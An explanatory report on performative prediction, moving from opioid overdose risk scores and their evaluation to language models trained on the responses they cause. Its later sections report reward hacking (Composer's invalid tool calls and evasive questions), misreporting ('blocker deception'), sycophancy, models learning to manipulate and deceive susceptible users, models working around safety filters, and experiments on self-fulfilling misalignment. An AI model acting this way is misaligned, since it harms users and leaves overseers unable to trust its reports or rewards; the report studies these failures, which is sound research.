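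Version 4 was more accurate than version 3, with an AUC of 0.799 against 0.781. This does not show that feedback was harmless, because the researchers tested both versions on data from when doctors could see version 3's scores. If doctors had prevented some of the admissions that version 3 predicted, version 3 would look less accurate than it was, and version 4 could gain accuracy by learning where doctors had intervened. Version 4 also uses different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining.

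Liley and colleagues also fitted a model to early data and found that it remained accurate for the next three years. Weak feedback would explain this, but so would version 3 influencing doctors to the same degree throughout.

### Whether retraining settles

Claim 3, that retraining settles when feedback is weak, has not been tested for overdose risk scores. No public study appears to follow a prescription-based score through retraining on data that an earlier version influenced. The known updates of NarxCare's score and STORM appear to use data from before clinicians saw either score.

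The simulations are consistent with the claim but do not test it. Performance levelled off when doctors prevented a few deaths, and false positives kept rising when the model's errors caused deaths. But neither team measured how much the data changed when the model changed, and the boosted decision trees that Vaid and colleagues used do not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem.

Confirming the claim for a real score would offer little reassurance, because feedback in the labels can be much weaker than the effect on patients. In the example with reviews and no dismissals, a prediction of 2.4 percent raises the recorded rate to 2.7 percent. In Hardt's formula, that is a feedback strength of 0.125, so retraining would settle quickly at about 2.74 percent. If the system recorded every overdose, a prediction of 4 percent would lower the rate to 3 percent, a feedback strength of −0.25.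 The incomplete records therefore make the feedback appear half as strong and in the opposite direction.

Whether predictions settle may also be the wrong standard while the drug supply keeps changing. Hardt proved that if feedback stays weak enough, retraining gradually erases the first model's influence, even if the predictions never settle on fixed values. Researchers could test for this by having two comparable groups of hospitals start with different versions of a score and retrain on their own patients. If feedback is weak enough, the two groups' predictions should become more alike, even if fentanyl is raising the risk in both.

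Researchers would need to know which version each hospital used, what score each clinician saw, and what the clinician did next. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid and colleagues want health systems to track everyone affected by a model's predictions, which would provide some of this information. Researchers would also need outcomes for patients who no longer have a doctor or a prescription, covering at least a year after their last prescription. The developers of the Pennsylvania model linked prescriptions to individual death records but could match hospital and ambulance data only by county, so they could not tell which patients had survived an overdose.

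Researchers would have to withhold the score from some randomly chosen hospitals to separate its effect from that of changes in the drug supply. They would also need roughly 43,000 patients in each group, almost as many as the STORM trial had in total, to distinguish reliably between 24 and 27 recorded overdoses per 1,000 patients.

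## Why accuracy after deployment does not show whether a score helps

A deployed score can become less accurate because it helps patients, or more accurate because it harms them, so checking whether it still predicts overdoses can mislead people about whether it helps. The check does cost much less than a trial that withholds the score from randomly chosen hospitals.

Suppose a score divides 2,000 patients into two equal groups and flags everyone in the first. Without the score, 10 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second would overdose within a year. Doctors keep treating the second group as before. If they respond to the flag by withdrawing care, such as a long-standing prescription, the first group's risk rises to 15 percent. If they respond with naloxone and closer follow-up, the risk falls to 5 percent.

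| | Before the score | Care withdrawn | Better care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overdoses among 1,000 flagged patients | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Overdoses among 1,000 others | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Precision | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

When a score has only two values, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Withdrawing care improves all three measures of accuracy even though it causes 50 overdoses, while better care worsens them even though it prevents 50. If better care cut the first group's risk to 2 percent, the AUC would be 0.5 and the score would look worthless.

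A hospital's response to a prediction can make the predicted outcome less or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict readmission, where a high risk prompts extra follow-up, with models that predict death, where a high risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

### When a rising AUC means harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved a relationship between the AUC and patients' outcomes in a simple setting with two groups of patients and one treatment. Before deployment, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose prediction is above a cutoff. The model may predict a bad outcome, such as an overdose, or a good one, such as survival. The share of patients in each group stays the same. Deployment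 counts as harmful if either group fares worse than it did under the old policy.

Some researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC rises or stays the same after deployment. The term usually means instead that using a prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely.

The proof relies on the fact that exactly one group's treatment changes, because doctors used to treat both groups alike and now treat only one. The other group's outcomes stay the same, so the AUC rises if the change widens the gap between the two groups' risks and falls if it narrows the gap. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can therefore tell from the AUC whether that group benefited.

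Without that knowledge, a higher AUC is ambiguous. Suppose all 2,000 patients had been taking a drug with dangerous side effects, and doctors now stop it for the low-risk group. If that group's risk falls from 2 to 1 percent, the AUC rises from 0.68 to 0.72 and patients are better off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner than they would have with it. Their earlier deaths widen the survival gap between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC.

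These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a model that passes validation before deployment can still cause harm. In simulations without extreme treatment effects, some harmful deployments raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

The rule does not apply directly to overdose scores, because doctors never treated all opioid patients alike and a score can change the care of both groups. If better care cut the two risks in the example from 10 to 8 percent and from 2 to 1 percent, the AUC would rise to 0.70 even though both groups had benefited. The researchers recommend the rule only for judging past deployments that nobody had evaluated properly, not for approving new models.

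### Calibration before and after deployment

A second theorem in the same paper applies to a model that is calibrated on historical data and that doctors then use to decide whom to treat. If the model is still calibrated afterwards, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the group's average outcome. So if a hospital finds that its score is still calibrated after deployment, acting on the score did not change any group's average outcome.

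A score can have large effects even if the average outcome does not change. Suppose that half of the 1,000 flagged patients have doctors who respond to the score by withdrawing care, and half have doctors who respond by improving it. Without the score, each half would have had 50 overdoses. With it, the first half has 75 and the second has 25. The total is still 100, so calibration and the AUC are unchanged, but the score has caused 25 overdoses and prevented 25 others.

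Poor calibration after deployment shows that something changed, but not what. The flagged group's risk could rise from 10 to 15 percent because doctors withdrew prescriptions or because of fentanyl. Retraining removes even this sign of change. If the model in the example is refitted after doctors withdraw care, it predicts 15 percent for the flagged group, so it is perfectly calibrated and has a higher AUC than the original.

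*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a low survival prediction could lead to the death it forecasts in patients with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model gives such a patient a 9 percent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10 percent. The patient dies without it, and the retrained model gives the next such patient an even lower chance.

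In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh had already warned about the opposite problem, in which a model appears to degrade faster when it and the resulting treatment work better. They cautioned that refitting the model may not be the best response, and proposed modelling the outcome and the treatment together.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed…* that adding treatments to a model is not enough. Doctors deciding whether to intervene need the "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the risk if they do nothing.

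### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

One remedy is to replace a patient's single overdose risk estimate with two, one for continuing the current dose and another for tapering it. These estimates are closer to what a doctor needs than counterfactual risk, which describes only what would have happened without the score.

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows why ordinary methods do not provide such estimates. PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke built from the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders, includes blood pressure medication as an input. In one example, it gives a woman who smokes and takes the medication a five-year risk of 11 percent. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8 percent. The likely explanation is that people who take the medication have a history of high blood pressure that the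 model does not include, so the lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

Fitting the model only to untreated people would give about the same misleading 8 percent. Ignoring treatment does not solve the problem either. QRISK3, a British score that guides statin prescribing, does not account for statins that people started after their risk was assessed, so someone may have a low score because similar people later took the drug.

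To estimate risk under each treatment from ordinary records, analysts must measure everything that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They must also not adjust for consequences of the treatment or use samples whose selection depends on treatment and outcome. For opioids, measuring everything that affects both is the hardest requirement to meet, as the disputes over tapering studies show. Randomised trials of the treatment remove this requirement, but they are usually small and exclude many kinds of patient.

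### Holdout groups

With a holdout group, analysts don't need to measure doctors' reasons. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing some patients at random before each update and not calculating their scores. Doctors give these patients the best care available without a score. Analysts fit the next version of the score to the holdout group's outcomes, and doctors use that version for everyone else. Because the group is random, the new version estimates counterfactual risk even if nobody recorded how doctors responded to the old one.

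Outcomes among patients who had a score but received no extra treatment do not show how the treated patients would have done without it. Doctors chose not to treat the first group, often for reasons that also affect their risk.

If the score is beneficial, patients in the holdout group miss out on that benefit. Enlarging the group denies the benefit to more people but makes the score more accurate for everyone else. Suppose that a health system has 100,000 patients, that 4 percent overdose without a score, and that a perfectly fitted score would cut this to 3 percent. Suppose also that a score fitted to n holdout patients leaves the overdose rate above 3 percent by 10/n, which is 1 percentage point for 1,000 patients and 0.1 for 10,000. Total overdoses are then lowest, at 3,190, when the holdout group has 10,000 people. They rise to 3,510 if the group has either 2,000 or 50,000.

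Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen holdout group, excess harm per patient falls as the population grows. Excess harm is the harm beyond the minimum doctors could achieve if they knew every patient's counterfactual risk. If the population grows eightfold, total excess harm grows about fourfold with such holdout groups and sufficiently frequent updates, but at least eightfold if developers never update the score or keep refitting it to data it has influenced.

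However, the proof assumes that a score does more good the closer it is to counterfactual risk. That assumption is uncertain for overdose scores. A health system can test it by comparing the holdout patients' outcomes with everyone else's, which amounts to a continuing randomised trial.

### Randomised rollouts

Doctors who see scores for some patients may learn what raises a score and use that knowledge when treating the holdout group. A cluster randomised trial reduces this problem by assigning whole clinics or groups of clinicians to use the score or go without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best way to find out whether deployment is safe. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* had already recommended that clinical guidelines on using prognostic models rest on studies of the models' effect on patients.

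A state could test NarxCare by hiding the scores at randomly chosen clinics while leaving the prescription record visible. Doctors at all the clinics would still make the required lookup, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the score. But patients often see several prescribers and pharmacists, some of whom would still see the score, so the measured effect would be smaller than the true one.

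Trials of rare outcomes also need many patients. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the overdose rate from 1 to 0.8 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 35,000 patients in each group. Randomising whole clinics raises the number further, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes.

A stepped rollout like the STORM trial's may be easier for hospitals to accept, but once the last site has switched, no comparison group remains. If the health system later retrains the score or changes how doctors must respond to it, it cannot measure the effect of that change without again holding back some sites for comparison.

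### Patients on either side of a threshold

Even after a health system has deployed a score everywhere, its analysts may be able to compare patients just above and just below a threshold. Under STORM's lower threshold of 6.09 percent, a patient with a predicted risk of 6.2 percent was due a case review and one with 6.0 percent was not, though their risks would otherwise be nearly the same. If 6 percent of patients just below the threshold and 5 percent of those just above it had an overdose or suicide-related event, the 1-percentage-point difference would estimate the effect of the label and the required review.

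This works only if nothing else changes at the threshold and nobody can adjust a record to move a patient across it. Analysts also need the scores that clinicians saw. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues require the same for learning a prediction's effect from ordinary data.

The method is inexpensive and withholds nothing from patients, but it needs many patients close to the threshold and measures the effect only for them. A review might help a patient with a score of 6.2 percent and do nothing for one with a score of 40 percent. The method also does not measure the effect of displaying the score, since doctors see a percentage for patients on both sides of the threshold.

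### Monitoring a score in use

A score that helped at first may stop working when the drug supply or prescribing changes, but ordinary monitoring can raise a false alarm when doctors' responses are effective. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts hospital readmission. If clinicians arrange follow-up appointments for flagged patients and these prevent readmissions, the model's measured precision falls. The paper therefore defines accuracy by what would happen under a stated treatment. Hospitals can then monitor average accuracy, accuracy in chosen subgroups, or whether predictions are too extreme for any kind of patient. The last check is the strictest and can detect trouble sooner, but an alarm may reflect a problem in only a very small group.

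An earlier paper, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), tests the simpler approach of monitoring only patients who received standard care. It shows that this can work under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same prediction and recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to how patients would fare under standard care.

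The second condition allows the choice to be related to risk, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose patients with a certain score have a 10 percent risk under standard care, but doctors give extra treatment to the sickest, so the rest have a 7 percent risk. If the rate among the rest later rises to 9 percent and the bias is still 3 points, the whole group's risk under standard care has risen to 12 percent.

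The method adds up evidence that outcomes are departing from the established pattern and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. When researchers applied it to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, it raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A version of the calculator that they continually retrained stayed calibrated.

Monitoring becomes slower when doctors trust a score so much that few high-risk patients remain under standard care. With opioids, the bias could also change suddenly, for example if a prosecution made local doctors refuse riskier patients. Even perfect monitoring of this kind would show only whether the score still predicts risk under standard care, not whether using it helps patients.

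### Whether withholding a score is ethical

Nobody knows whether an overdose score helps patients until someone has tested it, and it could plausibly harm them by prompting doctors to stop prescriptions. Some people object to holdout groups and randomised rollouts because they withhold warnings from patients who may die of an overdose. This objection assumes that the warnings help, but until the score is tested, the patients without warnings may be safer. Deploying a score everywhere at once also exposes patients to an uncertain effect, and it leaves no comparison group for measuring that effect.

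Holdout patients can keep all established care. Their doctors can still look up prescriptions, see a recorded overdose and provide naloxone. A trial can also have a safety board that stops it early if one group is clearly doing worse.

The objection to a holdout group is much stronger once a trial has shown that a score saves lives. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout group may still be justified, because without one the score becomes less accurate for everyone as the world changes. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score would be unacceptable. A health system would then have to rely on threshold comparisons and monitoring, which give less certain answers.

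### The verdict on claim 4

Claim 4 is true in the sense that a model can be stable and accurate without being good. In the earlier proofs, "good" meant having a low loss on the data a model produces. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that an accurate model can also harm patients, although they consider a single deployment rather than a model that has become stable through retraining.

No one knows whether any overdose score in use is both accurate and harmful. McElfresh and colleagues wrote in 2023 that NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score had "never been clinically evaluated". More studies of its accuracy alone could not show whether it harms patients. The STORM trial measured patients' outcomes, but it tested the effect of requiring reviews and found no clear change in overdoses.

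Accuracy before deployment is still worth measuring, because a score that ranks patients no better than chance cannot direct scarce help to those most at risk. Good accuracy is a reason to run a trial, but the trial is still needed to find out whether the score helps.

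## Language models that learn from the responses they cause

A risk score learns from recorded outcomes such as overdoses, while a language model learns from text, people's ratings, and rewards that developers compute from users' behaviour. A deployed language model can alter all three. Users rate its answers, and developers train later versions on the ratings. Its text spreads online and enters the training data of other models. It may also change what people ask, believe or write, which affects the ratings and text they produce afterwards.

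### Ratings and user behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. A model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's account does not compare versions trained with and without the ratings, so it is unclear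 how much the ratings contributed.

The update did well in most pre-release tests, but none of the tests that could block a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results.

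The A/B test had the same weakness as the training because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people rate flattery highly, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, and a test based on ratings then favours that model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

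Experiments with simulated users suggest that training on ratings can do more serious harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings in four settings. In each round, the researchers trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

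| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
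| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not say the users were gullible. The model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Those tests don't include the cues that triggered the behaviour, and a tester who read real conversations at random would find a susceptible user in only about one of every fifty.

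Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy chats but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead nudged users to give up on their trips, which is harder to detect.

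Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward, so their results show what training can do with exploitable ratings but not how many real users give them. They acknowledge that the setting for advice on harmful steps is unrealistic. The GPT-4o episode makes the general concern more credible, since real ratings probably contributed to a milder form of the same problem.

Some developers now retrain models on live user behaviour many times a week. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests it before release. Because the cycle is short, nearly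 all the training data come from the version that Cursor is about to update. In A/B tests, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how Cursor calculated its rewards. The model reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward again.

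Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when a model learns from real users, because people trying to get work done notice when it fails. This is plausible for code, since a programmer often finds out quickly whether a program works. It is much less reassuring for flattery or bad personal advice, which a user may enjoy at the time.

### Generated text in later training data

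Models can also learn from earlier models' writing without anyone rating it. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) repeatedly retrained a language model on data that included its own output. They used logical expressions because a program can check whether they are correct. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and the loss of variety depended on the share of generated data. Fresh data slowed this loss but did not stop it.

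Hardt's 2026 theory of retraining is more optimistic. It assumes that each new model learns from a mixture of real text and the previous model's output, that the patterns in real text never change, and that the model fits unlimited data perfectly. Let P* stand for the probability of each possible next word in real text, Pₜ for the current model's probabilities, and λ for the generated share of the data. Then:

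Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

Each round multiplies the model's error by λ, the fraction of the data that is generated. If that fraction is 90 percent, about 35 percent of the original error remains after ten rounds.

The error can still disappear if the share of fresh data shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If the fresh shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and the error eventually disappears. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the original error never disappears.

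The error shrinks much more slowly if developers keep all the old data and add to it. If half of each addition is fresh, cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly 100 times as many rounds. If only a tenth is fresh, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many.

These results may be more favourable than the experiment's because Hardt assumes unlimited data. A phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a random sample of 10,000. A model trained on a sample without the phrase may never produce it. Fresh data can bring the phrase back, but other rare phrases will drop out, so the model's output could remain less varied than real text.

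A language model trained repeatedly on its own output may become more politically skewed even if the quality of its writing is preserved. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports an experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, and US political news. The model's political skew grew with each round of training. Three countermeasures failed to stop this, even when the researchers had controlled model collapse, the drop in performance that can follow repeated training on generated text.

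### Text about misaligned AI

Training data also contain a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research on models that deceive their developers. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model trained on such text behaves as the text describes.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

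The researchers then gave the models questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. For example, a model designing its successor could make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. The invented documents covered situations from the first set of questions but not from the second.

| Training text | Misaligned answers, situations in the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
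| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that bad ones harm. The documents about misaligned AI raised misaligned answers by only 6 percentage points in the situations they covered, and had no effect in others. After further safety and helpfulness training, the model trained on those documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Removing discussion of AI reduced misaligned answers, but it removed harmless discussion too, so the reduction can't be attributed specifically to removing stories about bad AI.

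The benefit of good examples may not carry over to stronger models or more realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then gave all three copies training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

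The three copies still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about aligned AI and the copy trained on text about misaligned AI behaved similarly, and both did at least as well as the third. The three did not differ significantly on average in tests where the model acted as an agent, for example by attempting impossible coding tasks. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment failures of either kind may make the topic more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour later.

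The misaligned conduct in the documents was invented, so neither experiment tested a complete feedback loop, in which a deployed model misbehaves, people write about it, and a later model learns from what they write.

### Changes in what people ask and write

Hardt's guarantee for generated text depends on real text staying the same, but people who use language models may start to write differently. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of this. Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) found that help from language models alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's writing. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI assistance makes the content people create more similar. Another study found that biased writing assistants shift users' opinions on the subject they write about. If later models learn from this writing,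 or from ratings by people whose opinions have shifted, adding more human data will not fully remove the earlier models' influence.

People also change what they ask for. In its second account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. It gave no figures, and new users or changing habits could explain the change as well as anything the model did. The change still affected safety, because OpenAI had not made this use a primary focus, and a sycophantic answer does more damage to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone asking for a recipe.

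Other people may stop asking. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group that is served badly by a model and then supplies less data for the next version.

Wei and colleagues modelled how a model and its users influence each other. In each round, a simulated user chooses among the model's outputs, the model learns from the chosen ones, and the user's preferences move towards the model's average output. If training uses only these choices, whatever type of output has a large enough early advantage takes over. If training also includes enough real data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts.

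They tested this with an image generator that began by producing ten kinds of picture in roughly equal numbers. When the simulated user initially preferred aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the output to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the user initially preferred cats, cats rose instead. When real pictures made up 90 percent of the training data, all ten kinds stayed close to equal with either preference. When real pictures made up half the data and the user preferred aeroplanes, the shares of frogs, horses, ships and trucks each fell to between 6 and 8 percent.

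However, the experiment provides little evidence about changing preferences. The user's preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so about four fifths of the original preference remained at the end. The aeroplanes came to dominate mainly because the user had strongly preferred them from the start.

Developers also can't use the theory to work out how much real data they need. For the experiment's settings, the formula guarantees a single end point only if generated pictures make up less than about one in ten billion of the training data. In the experiment itself, the two runs reached similar end points even when generated pictures made up one in ten.

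### When training rewards a model for changing its data

A chatbot that gives popular advice may change what its users ask for next. This change is a side effect if training would have favoured the same advice even if users had stayed the same. If training favoured the advice because the change in users brought the chatbot higher rewards, the chatbot has learned a tendency to cause that change. The difference matters because further training tends to strengthen a learned tendency, and a more capable model may find more effective ways to act on it.

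In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how such a tendency can arise. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. The change can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicts. But if developers judge a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, it can improve either by understanding its readers better or by making them more predictable. The incentive to change readers is hidden if the training method doesn't let the recommender learn from the benefit of doing so.

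Ordinary retraining usually hides this incentive because it fits each model to existing data, but searching for the performatively optimal model reveals it. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare performative prediction to a decision process in which each action is deploying a model. In those terms, a developer who searches for the best action deliberately rewards models for their effects on people.

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which training methods reveal the incentive. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next turn. The program can make its next task easier by accepting a larger error now.

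In the second test, a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the training to count only the immediate reward, so the program should always defect. If it learns to cooperate, it is responding to an incentive that the training should have hidden.

Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often failed, because this selection favours copies that have made their own future tasks easier. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the second test even without this selection, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Setting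 a program to ignore the future is therefore not a reliable safeguard.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers used the service less if its top stories did not interest them. Recommenders trained with the selection step became accurate sooner than those trained without it, but they also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. These larger changes appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

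As a remedy, the researchers moved each program between copies of its environment, so that any benefit from its changes went to another program. This largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These simulations were designed so that a program could gain from changing its data. Williams and colleagues relate their later language-model experiments to this idea, but only some of the results fit it well. In the therapy chats, users already wanted encouragement, so the model exploited a preference it had not created. The advice setting fits better, because the model made users more likely to take a harmful step, which improved their later ratings in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to make the model noticeably more harmful.

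Composer's broken tool calls are a real example from a product in use. They raised the model's rewards by removing failures from the training data. Dismissed patients can also disappear from a risk score's data, but ordinary retraining does not reward the score for driving them away.

Developers can unintentionally create such a reward when they choose between deployed versions. If doctors respond to one version of a risk score by withdrawing care and to another by improving it, the harmful version may have the higher AUC, and a health system that keeps the more accurate version will keep the harmful one. An A/B test could similarly favour a chatbot that makes its users more dependent on it, if dependent users give higher ratings. A short test limits this risk because users have little time to change. OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction should reduce the reward for flattery, but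 it could also increase the reward for changing what satisfies users.

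## Designing alignment evaluations for models that change their own training signal

Developers of a model that learns from its users have to decide whose reactions to measure, for how long, and what to compare them with. They also have to decide which questions to ask the model before release.

### What developers tested in 2026

Developers describe their alignment evaluations in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most tests use situations prepared in advance. One set uses past conversations in which earlier models responded badly. Another places the model in a realistic workplace and counts unauthorised purchases, leaked data and similar harms. In the mental health tests, a simulated user reacts to each answer, so a conversation can go wrong gradually.

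OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a way to test a new model on past conversations with an existing one. Researchers cut each conversation off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and count the replies that break a rule. OpenAI used conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to forecast that about 47 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would violate its harassment policy. It later replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to test Astra. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 attempts by Astra and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

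Some evidence comes from people using the new model. OpenAI's staff worked with Astra under restrictions before wider internal use. Since the launch, automated monitors have checked all of Astra's work that involves tools. Anthropic combined an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 with monitoring of its own staff's use, which caught rare cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks. Another Anthropic assessment includes reports from pilot users.

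| Test | Source of the inputs | Do people respond to the new model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenging prompts | Conversations that earlier models handled badly | No |
| Simulated users | Language models playing users | No, only simulated people do |
| Deployment simulation | A broad sample of past use | No |
| Internal monitoring | Employees' work | Yes |
| Monitoring after launch | Customers' use | Yes |

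The theory of performative prediction shows what the tests without human responses leave out. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the replacement's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The first part is the new model's loss on data that the old model produced, and deployment simulation estimates nearly the same quantity. The part in square brackets is steering, the change in loss caused by people's response to the new model. A developer can observe steering only by letting people use the new model.

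### Repeating fixed tests for every version

If the prompts and the grading stay the same, a large change in the results must come from the model, not from new users or world events. Using fixed tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, its November model, more often left out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault discussed in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as "blocker deception". Fixed tests can also cover dangerous situations that rarely occur in ordinary use, without hurting anyone.

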